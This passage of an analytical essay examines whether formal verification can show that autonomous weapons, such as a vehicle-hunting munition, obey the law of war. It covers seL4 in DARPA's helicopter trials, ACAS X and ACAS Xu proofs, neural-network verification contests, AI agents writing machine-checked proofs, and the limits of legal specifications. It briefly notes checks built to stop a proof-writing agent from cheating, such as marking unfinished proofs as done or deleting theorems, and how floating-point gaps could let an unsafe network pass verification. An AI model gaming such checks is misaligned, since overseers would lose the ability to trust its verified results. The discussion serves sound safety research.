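DARPA, the US military's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and that Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, before this work, professional hackers had gained enough control of the helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

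Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software of the mission computer, which handles communications and the camera. They first ran the existing software on top of seL4, then divided it into isolated compartments, and finally rewrote the most critical parts. They left the camera software, including any weaknesses it had, unchanged in its own compartment.

In February 2017 the hackers attacked the helicopter again, this time during a flight in Arizona with people on board. They had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given them full control of the camera's compartment. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

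The flight was a single test against one team's attacks. The proofs give reason to expect other attacks from the camera's compartment to fail too, but nobody proved that the whole helicopter was secure. Most of its software had no proof of correctness, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they argued only informally from the theorems about seL4 to the security of the whole system. Their detailed analysis of the quadcopter also excluded radio jamming, which an enemy would try.

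In the vehicle-hunting munition, this kind of isolation could stop a hacked camera from overwriting the software that keeps the munition inside its permitted area, but it would not stop the camera from sending a false picture of a tank. Klein and colleagues note the same limit for the helicopter, where an attacker who controlled the camera could still send incorrect data to the software that manages the mission. Work on this kind of use continues, and in a 2025 presentation Collins Aerospace described an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for autonomous aircraft.

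### Collision avoidance in the air

ACAS X advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace a system from the 1970s. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) set out to prove when its advice is safe. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

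This is a hybrid system because it combines discrete decisions (the advice) with continuous motion (the flight). ACAS X chooses its advice from a huge table of scores that was too complicated to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advice always prevents a near-collision.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared, and so reaches the advised rate within about 3.1 seconds. After that, the aircraft's total climb is at least 25t − 39 feet, where t is the number of seconds since the pilot began to respond, and it exceeds 100 feet after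 about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot responds immediately, the advice is therefore safe as long as the aircraft need more than 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses this proof, gives the form of the theorem:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)∗] nocol

L is the condition that the aircraft are in the safe region for the current advice, and init covers some simple starting conditions. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round, ACAS X either issues new advice that satisfies L or leaves the old advice in place, the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies with it, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds. If the encounter starts safely, the aircraft never nearly collide (nocol).

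The theorem covers infinitely many flight paths, but only those in which the other aircraft holds a constant vertical speed, neither aircraft turns, and the advised pilot responds within a stated delay and with a stated acceleration. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes some of these restrictions by treating the two pilots as players in a game, since each pilot's actions may interfere with the other's manoeuvre. This approach is a better starting point for weapons, which face opponents who interfere on purpose.

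Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the advice in the real table. They checked all 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores, which took a computer cluster about eight days. Among the roughly 196 billion in which the system had given no earlier advice, they found about 15 billion where the table's advice failed the safe-region condition although other available advice would have met it. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X could correct itself a few seconds later. When the researchers allowed for later corrections and checked all 648 billion situations, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on the delays and accelerations they assumed. Not all of these were dangerous, because the safe-region conditions are stricter than safety requires.

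In one real fault, ACAS X advised a pilot not to climb. Unless the system later changed its advice, this caused a near-collision that would not have happened if the pilot had carried on as before. The developers had already found this behaviour through simulation and were correcting it. The proof and the simulations revealed the fault independently, which is some evidence that both methods were checking the right thing.

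Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison with the table a thorough test, "but not a verification". The aircraft will usually be in states between the stored points, where ACAS X estimates the scores from neighbouring points, and the researchers had no guarantee for those states. They had proved a theorem about advice that stays within the safe regions, but had only tested whether ACAS X's advice stays within them.

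### The first useful proofs about neural networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turning left or right. Its lookup table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the computers on some aircraft, so developers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLU units. Earlier methods could verify networks with only about 20 such units.

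Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities. It searches for an input that violates the specification, and if it can show that none exists, the specification holds. During the search, it lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU rule, then repairs the violation. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, only if it has to repair the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

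The researchers checked ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The tool proved another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks after about four and a half days of computing, but ran out of time on the other four. For one network, the tool found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

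Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their results were therefore not strictly guaranteed. They also checked only properties of single pieces of advice, and left it to later work to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid collisions.

### What verifiers can do now

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes 186 problems about them and gives each tool less than two minutes per problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part this year. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams that year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The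 problems now include much larger networks.

| Network | Size | What a tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | The advice is right throughout a stated region of positions and speeds |
| Controller for a small quadcopter | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | The controller keeps the aircraft stable |
| Vision transformer | About 70,000 parameters, 32 × 32 pixel images | The label stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
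| Classifier for objects in a room | Up to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same after small changes to some or all of 150,528 pixel values |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still marks the object after small changes to the image |

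The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That rate is high, but the researchers who set the problems chose them partly to suit the tools and the time limits. A deliberately simple verifier that tries an attack and then a bound, with no splitting, solved 46 percent.

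The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only a few pixels of an image can change, most units in a network cannot switch between active and inactive, so even a very large network may leave few cases to examine. The vision transformers are hard to verify despite their small size because their calculations are more complicated. The researchers who proposed them had to cut them to two or three layers, and the resulting networks label only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. For the object detector, they replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

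Almost all of the proofs about images are local, meaning that each covers small changes to one image. For the vision transformers, an image consists of 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one, a single proof covers up to 3^3,072 images, or about 10^1,466. But there are about 10^7,398 possible images, and the proof does not cover the others. It would apply to a picture of a tank with slight sensor noise, but not to the same tank from another angle or under a net. A person also has to label the original image, so the proof still depends on a test oracle.

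Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but its accuracy falls as they try to prove more. One of this year's problem sets uses image classifiers trained this way, which choose among ten labels. When colour values could change by up to 2/255, one network labelled 84 percent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and stable for 66 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still fairly slight to the eye, a network of the same design labelled only 57 percent correctly, with a proof for 35 percent. An army would be unlikely to accept a tank classifier that mislabelled about two images in five, even if engineers could prove that some of its labels were correct and stable.

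Researchers have extended verification to more of the tasks that a weapon's vision software performs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that verification now applies to object detection and to quantised networks, which store their parameters with fewer digits so that they can run on small devices. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks that locate several key points on an object, checking the points jointly instead of one at a time.

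Controllers are easier to verify than vision networks because they usually have few inputs and only a few simple layers. But a controller's output moves the vehicle, which changes the controller's next input, so a tool has to combine bounds on the network's output with reachability analysis, which calculates the set of positions the vehicle could reach. Each step overestimates this set slightly, and after many steps the set may be too large to prove anything.

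*From Decoupled to Coupled* describes several ways to join a camera to a controller in one proof, such as simplifying the vision network or modelling how the camera forms an image. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network, placed in front of it, generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and a proof can cover every view the second network can generate across a range of positions. The proof does not establish whether a real camera would ever see something else.

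Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from a new tool with a bug. Rounding can cause errors because many tools are designed for exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. In borderline cases, an input may violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another. As a longer-term goal, the organisers want verifiers to produce a proof of each property they report as established, so that a separate program can check it.

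### Proofs written by AI

Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but passing these tests does not prove that the tool is correct. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It beat established tools, including those that finished second, third and fourth in 2025.

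AI can also write the proof itself. The AI's reliability then matters much less, because a proof assistant checks every step. Until recently the results were modest. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier systems for Coq that proved 12 to 48 percent of the theorems they attempted, mostly about simpler kinds of program. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* gave an example from seL4 in which two AI models identified the theorem's source but could not correctly apply a proof method specific to seL4.

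By July, Kan and colleagues had a system that proved every theorem they gave it. They used Claude Code with a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not tell it how to approach a proof. The agent reads the source file, writes a complete proof and submits it to the checker. If the checker rejects the proof, the agent receives the error message and tries again, up to 30 times. Other checks block cheating, such as marking an unfinished proof as finished, assuming the conclusion as an axiom or deleting the theorem.

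The AI system's main test was Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. A single proof in Iris can take an expert hours or days. The system proved all 4,257 theorems in the four core parts of Iris, and another 217 that establish the safety of standard libraries for the programming language Rust. It also proved all 318 theorems in a collection of which earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight.

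People had already stated these theorems and arranged them in a workable order, which is much of the work in a new project. Most of the theorems also had published proofs, some of which the model may have seen in training. Two other results make it less likely that the model succeeded by recalling proofs. The system proved 72 Iris theorems that nobody had yet carried over to Lean, another proof assistant. In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* described how an AI, guided by a person, produced one long proof about a compiler, a program that translates code into another form. Nobody had proved this result before.

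Kan and colleagues think verified software is still rare mainly because proofs take so much labour to write. If AI can do most of that work, armed forces could get proofs for much more of a weapon's conventional software, such as the code that arms the warhead, keeps the munition inside its permitted area or handles an abort. Engineers could also renew the proofs after every update, which would be much easier than repeating thousands of trials. An AI agent could try to repair the proofs overnight, and the checker would reject any that no longer held. AI would help less with the tank classifier, where the obstacles are the number of cases and the lack of a precise description of what a tank looks like.

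Even if AI makes proofs easier to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a munition must not strike below 300 metres, but an engineer writes the limit in the specification as 300 feet, which is about 91 metres. The AI could prove that the software respects the written limit, and the proof checker would accept the proof, even though the software allows a strike at 100 metres.

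## Whether the law of war can be written as a specification

To prove that a weapon complies with the law of war, engineers would first need a specification of that law. Premise 7 is that no specification can capture all of it. Some legal limits are easy to express mathematically, but others depend on words such as "surrender" and "excessive", which people apply by judgement and nobody has defined in terms of sensor readings.

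### Rules about places and times

Suppose a commander authorises the vehicle-hunting munition to strike only inside an area A and only until a time T. The specification is:

for every time t: strike(t) → (impact(t) ∈ A and t ≤ T)

Here strike(t) means that the munition begins its final dive at time t, impact(t) is the point where that dive will end, and the arrow means "only if". Everything to the right of the arrow is a comparison between measurable quantities, so engineers can try to prove that the software follows the rule. They have to allow for errors in the instruments. If the munition can land up to 30 metres from the point its software calculates, the software should strike only when that point is at least 30 metres inside the boundary of A. The munition will then always land in A, as long as the 30-metre figure holds.

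A ban on strikes within 500 metres of any site on a list has the same form, with distances in place of the boundary. So does a rule that the munition must not begin a dive more than two seconds after it receives an abort order. That rule covers only orders the munition receives, so if the enemy jams the radio, the munition can dive after the operator sends an abort order and still satisfy the specification.

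A few treaty rules are close to specifications. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which the ICRC cites as a precedent, lets states lay unanchored contact mines only if they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten submunitions.

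A list of protected sites only approximates most of the law's protections. For hospitals, the list contains only coordinates. If doctors moved their patients into a barn yesterday, the munition could strike the barn without violating the specification, even though the law forbids the strike. A hospital can also lose its legal protection if the enemy fights from it, but the munition would still avoid the building.

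### A crew that surrenders

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. In the same notation, for every person p and time t:

attack(p, t) → not surrendered(p, t)

The ban on attacking a person who has surrendered can be written as a formula as short as the one about the area, but engineers can't use it in the same way. They would need a rule that takes sensor readings and returns "true" exactly when a person has surrendered, and no such rule exists. The ICRC notes that the law has no single agreed way to surrender. States disagree even about the white flag. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it only as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a weapon and raises both hands can also look much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

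A better camera would help with some of these cases. But if two situations produce identical sensor readings and only one is a surrender, any rule based on those readings gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. The treaty also protects people who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. This standard depends on what an attacker ought to have noticed, and it is unclear how to apply it when no person is watching.

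Engineers could replace "surrendered" with a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies surrender. For example, they could forbid a strike on any vehicle with a warm, person-sized object within ten metres. They could prove that the software obeys this rule, given the camera's measurements. But the rule would still allow a strike on a crew waving a shirt from the hatch, and it would forbid one on a tank advancing with infantry beside it.

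Alternatively, they could keep the legal term and assume that a detector recognises surrender correctly:

1. The munition strikes only if the detector reports no surrender.
2. Whenever a crew has surrendered, the detector reports it.
3. Therefore the munition never strikes a crew that has surrendered.

The engineers could probably prove line 1 in an afternoon, and line 3 follows by simple logic. Line 2 is the hard part. They can only test it by staging hundreds of surrenders, and real crews might surrender in ways the engineers never thought to stage.

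### Expected harm and military advantage

An engineer might write the proportionality rule as harm ≤ k × advantage, but harm and advantage have no agreed units, so k has no agreed value. The harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to property. The advantage of destroying a tank depends on the wider battle, so it can change greatly within days.

Choosing units would still leave the problem of how to weight them. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that someone has already found acceptable measures, and compare two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 scores 15 for force protection, which stands for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 scores 8 and 10. A higher weighted total means that the scenario is more suitable for the weapon. Three methods of calculating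 the weights gave these results:

| Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The last row comes from the only method that used a human expert's opinion. The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below 6/13, or about 0.46, and the law doesn't specify what that weight should be. A weighted sum is also an odd way to represent a prohibition, because a high enough score for force protection can make up for any score on proportionality, whereas the law prohibits any attack whose harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

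### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put such rules into software is the ethical governor, a 2009 prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It sits between the software that proposes a strike and the weapons. Each prohibition is a logical formula, such as "the target is identified and is near a cultural landmark". The governor blocks a proposed strike if any of these formulas is true of it, or if the rules of engagement don't require it. If a strike passes both tests, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that destroys the target with the least civilian harm.

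The governor assesses proportionality using a table with five levels of military necessity. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. A program can easily apply this table, but the designers said they made up its entries for the demonstration.

In one simulation, a drone running the governor found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

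These runs showed that software can apply coded rules of this kind, but there was no proof that it always applies them correctly. The design assumed that other software would identify targets accurately and report how certain it was. The governor's algorithm has a branch for a target that has surrendered, but neither scenario involved a surrender, and the perception software would have had to recognise one.

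### Proofs about ethical choices

Other researchers have proved properties of governors like this. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield worked on a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each possible action and uses safety and ethical rules to choose an action. They extended an existing verification method to check that the engine chooses correctly. According to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), they did this by developing a language for describing such engines, so that a model checker could examine engines described in it.

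Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, gave an agent an ethical policy for comparing plans. They proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", meaning that no other available plan ranks higher under the policy, given those beliefs.

Suppose the munition can strike, keep circling or crash itself in an empty field, and its policy ranks any harm to civilians as worse than losing the munition. If it classifies the vehicle below as a tank and detects no civilians nearby, it may strike. If the vehicle is really a tractor, the theorem is still true, because the munition chose the best plan given the information it had. The theorem also takes the ranking as given, so it could be proved just as well for a policy that ranked losing the munition as worse than harming civilians.

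A system that chooses the best available plan can still break the law, because every available plan might be unlawful. The approach suits an unmanned aircraft that is low on fuel and has to come down somewhere, an example from *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). A weapon, however, can nearly always hold its fire, so engineers could require that "do not strike" is always available and that the policy ranks it above every strike the policy classes as unlawful. More recent work uses deontic logic, which has symbols for "must" and "may". *Formal Raising* (2026) lists several examples, including Ghosh and Smith's drone case study. Deontic logic can express a prohibition directly, but someone still has to define which acts the prohibition covers.

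### ASIMOV and other ways of scoring compliance

DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme aims to measure ethical behaviour rather than prove it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system performs in it. The programme does not build weapons or write their algorithms. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The New Republic reported that the 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with another $22 million to follow in 2025.

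One of the seven, the software company Kitware, has since published a DARPA-funded benchmark with several partners. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks five principles for military AI into 135 results that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. The team then used 215 scenario settings to test a simulated quadcopter that searched for targets such as a mobile radar.

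The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But even in easy scenarios, it often marked targets when it should have held back because civilians were close, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. This failure is not very surprising, because the conditions they list for engaging a target concern how confident and consistent the identification is, and none of them mentions bystanders. The benchmark was useful because it revealed that a rule about bystanders was missing. Engineers could write a rule against marking a target within a set distance of a detected bystander, and could probably prove that the software obeys it.

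The benchmark's scores are easy to misread, though. In one worked example, a system passes two tasks, of difficulty 30 and 80, and scores 30, the lower of the two. In the next run it fails the easier task, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 80. The share of tasks passed, which the benchmark reports separately, falls from 100 to 50 percent. A reviewer who looked only at the score would think the system had improved. The difficulty ratings are also adjustable. In the example for detecting vehicles, they depend on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, which affect how hard a vehicle is to see but not how hard it is to decide whether a strike would be lawful.

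The US Military Academy at West Point is trying out a similar idea on people. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a training program that scores cadets' decisions about using such weapons. The score is a statistical model's confidence that a decision complies with the law. This may be a good way to start a classroom discussion, but a high score is evidence of compliance only if the model represents the law correctly.

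Another approach is to give AI systems a version of the law that software can apply as they operate. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose digital legal instruments that a program would evaluate each time a system acts, and suggest that a military mission plan could be one. They distinguish deterministic clauses from those that need "semantic evaluation". A time limit would be deterministic, while a clause about surrender would need someone or something to interpret it. They describe an architecture and list its formal specification and empirical validation as open questions.

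A language model could interpret the law, but reviewers would then have to test the model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) runs such tests on simulated military decisions. It separately measures whether models follow the legal rules on targeting and how much civilian harm they tolerate.

### Whether legal judgement resists numbers

The ICRC thinks the difficulty lies in the law itself. It argues that deciding whether someone is a combatant, or whether an object is a military objective, requires assessments of context and values that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell the weapons remains protected from attack, but one who is taking them to the enemy is participating directly in hostilities, and soldiers may attack that person while the participation lasts.

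The problem in this example is mainly missing information. A sentry who watches the theft can't see the thief's purpose either. But the sentry can shout, wait or ask a colleague, and if doubt remains, under the Protocol the person is presumed to be a civilian. Engineers could code that presumption if they could define doubt, for instance as a classifier's confidence below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold themselves.

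The argument is stronger for surrender, because people can surrender in ways that nobody has listed. A classifier might still eventually recognise surrender as often as soldiers do, just as classifiers recognise tanks even though nobody can define a tank in pixels. But engineers can't prove that a classifier is correct without a definition to compare it with. The ICRC's claim about formulas is therefore a convincing objection to proof, though a less convincing prediction of what machines will be able to do.

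Armed forces have sometimes attached numbers to civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* discusses the non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which military doctrine requires higher-level approval for a strike. Software could easily enforce this threshold, but the threshold only determines who must approve a strike. A strike below it may still be unlawful if the target has little military value.

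The ICRC also holds that the law requires people to make these assessments. If it is right, a state could not leave them to software even if the rules could be coded perfectly.

### Rules stricter than the law

A specification is useful if it forbids everything that the law forbids, even if it also forbids more. Let U be the set of unlawful strikes, which nobody can define precisely, and B a set of strikes that engineers can define. If U ⊆ B and the system never carries out a strike in B, it never carries out an unlawful one. The governor's rule about cemeteries was stricter than the law in this way, since the law doesn't protect soldiers merely because they are standing in a cemetery.

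Limiting strikes to places where they could harm no civilians or civilian objects works quite well for proportionality, because the expected civilian harm is then zero, which is not excessive by any measure. Software can't easily check that no civilians are present, but a commander can choose an area that civilians have left, and engineers can code its boundary. The ICRC recommends allowing autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. The remaining risks are that the commander is wrong about the area or that the strike has indirect effects outside it, such as cutting the power to a town.

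Surrender is harder to specify. A ban on targeting people would protect soldiers on foot from deliberate attack, but not a crew surrendering in or beside a tank. Engineers could allow strikes only on vehicles moving faster than ten kilometres an hour, assuming that crews stop before they surrender. They could code this rule because a radar can measure speed, but they could not prove that it covers every surrender, because a crew might drive towards the other side's lines with a white sheet tied to the gun. The rule would also exempt a stationary tank that was firing at troops, and an enemy who learned of the rule would stop all its tanks whenever a munition was overhead.

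Only a ban on all strikes is certain to exclude every unlawful one. Whenever engineers relax the ban to make the weapon more useful, someone has to argue that the rule still blocks every unlawful strike. A proof checker can't settle that argument, because it is partly about law and partly about how people behave in war.

The method is also better suited to prohibitions than to duties to act. The law requires attackers to give civilians effective advance warning of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. Engineers could forbid any strike unless a warning was broadcast at least an hour earlier, but this would not ensure that anyone heard or understood the warning.

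### Targets that are military by nature

Reviewers can also reduce the judgement needed by limiting what the weapon may attack. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, but other objects, such as a civilian lorry carrying soldiers, become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because their status changes less and they are easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A weapon that looks for utility trucks full of soldiers may well strike trucks full of refugees, while one that looks for a certain type of submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship.

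A specification can replace the legal term "military objective" with a physical description, such as "a tank of this model", which is much easier to check in a test.

The restriction helps most with a ship's defence gun. An incoming missile has no crew who could surrender and no civilians aboard. In empty water, a rule to fire only at small, fast objects that are just above the surface and heading for the ship excludes nearly everything the law forbids. Premise 7 is still literally true of such a weapon because the rule omits most of the law, but hardly any of the omitted law could apply there.

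It helps less with the vehicle-hunting munition. A tank is still military by nature when its crew are surrendering or civilians are close by. The ICRC accepts advance classification of such objects only "to some extent", because the law also requires that destroying the target offer a definite military advantage at the time. Destroying a tank that its crew abandoned last week may offer none. If a commander used the munition only against tanks, for a few hours, in an area that civilians had left, a specification could cover most of the relevant legal rules, but it would still need a proxy for surrender.

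## Whether a proof can cover every real circumstance

Even if the specification were perfect, a proof would show only that a model satisfies it. The other half of premise 7 is that no model captures the whole battlefield. Some critics of formal verification argue that mathematics cannot give certainty about any physical thing. Others appeal to theorems in logic about what one program can determine about another.

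### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer started a long dispute among computer scientists with an article called *Program verification*. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, from a program that runs on a machine and makes things happen. His argument has three steps:

1. A proof gives certainty only about abstract things, whose properties follow from axioms and definitions.
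2. A running program is a process in a physical machine, and people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

If engineers prove that the munition's software never orders a dive after an abort, then on Fetzer's view they have proved something about an abstract structure. A cracked solder joint in the munition could still start a dive.

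In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he had attacked a claim nobody in the field made. Fetzer replied that two of the field's founders, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had made it. He also gave the example of cruise missiles that reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, and suggested that his critics might like to go along on the flights to verify each new program.

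The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). In one reply he reported, Bevier, Smith and Young argued that verification is a physical science that aims at accurate prediction, and that the gap between a logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides. They accused verifiers of overselling their work and held that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

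Barwise thought that many people had confused a model with the thing it models. He quoted Hoare's well-known statement that people could deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. A reader pointed out that Hoare's phrase "in any given environment" was missing from the quotation. Barwise answered that the phrase was ambiguous. If it means a mathematical description of the environment, Hoare's claim can be true, but if it means the actual surroundings of a real computer, Fetzer is right.

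Ladkin (2019) offers a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification, and some specifications are impossible to violate, such as "The munition dives or it does not." A one-line proof shows that any real program on any real hardware satisfies this specification, so a physical program can be verified. This refutes Fetzer's claim as he worded it, but it doesn't help a reviewer, because broken hardware could violate any specification that rules something out.

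Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make it certain how a program will behave on a physical machine, and several of his critics agreed. His argument matters less in practice, because a proof changes what engineers have to test. Instead of testing the software on an enormous number of inputs, they must test whether the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes, which the manufacturer and the processor's other users have also been testing.

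Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel used in the helicopter trials, told him that they still test the parts of the kernel that the proof assumes are correct, configurations the proof does not cover, the kernel's timing, and how it works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that the specification describes what people wanted.

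### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even if messages go missing or a machine crashes. The researchers found the bugs by reviewing the code and testing it with faulty networks and files.

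| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible software libraries, the tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to everything else | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |

The bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the systems' environment. One system relied on the operating system to deliver each request whole, which it does not always do. Another depended on a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated update could replace a newer value with an older one, and a lost update might never reach the users of the server that missed it.

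Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind. They studied only three research prototypes, and the search may have missed some bugs. Still, the results suggest that the proofs prevented such bugs and that the remaining faults were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the edges. The researchers then built a testing tool that focused on those edges and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

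The munition has similar interfaces, where its verified controller connects to the radio, the altimeter and the camera. A proof about abort orders, for example, covers only the orders that the controller receives. If the radio splits an order into two packets and the controller recognises only whole orders, the munition may dive despite the order.

### Rounding errors in neural networks

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In a common 64-bit format, working out 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the format has no room for the extra 1. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Chips that do many additions at once may not always do them in the same order, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input, even on one machine.

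In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier that is right about the ideal network can still be wrong about the network as it runs. They also built networks that behaved differently in particular computing environments, and every verifier they tested missed this. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that a dishonest supplier could use the difference between the ideal and running networks to get an unsafe one accepted.

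Rounding differences are usually small in a network that nobody has tampered with, and they matter most where a proof has little margin. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. It proposes verifying the code that will actually run, including the order of its operations. The usual file formats for exchanging networks do not record enough detail for such verification. Engineers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which lets them put a firm limit on the rounding error.

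Engineers can therefore close this gap, though Szász and colleagues argue that the computation is much harder. A state that buys a classifier should ask for proofs about the exact software and hardware it will deploy, especially if it does not fully trust the supplier.

### Wind, cameras and enemies

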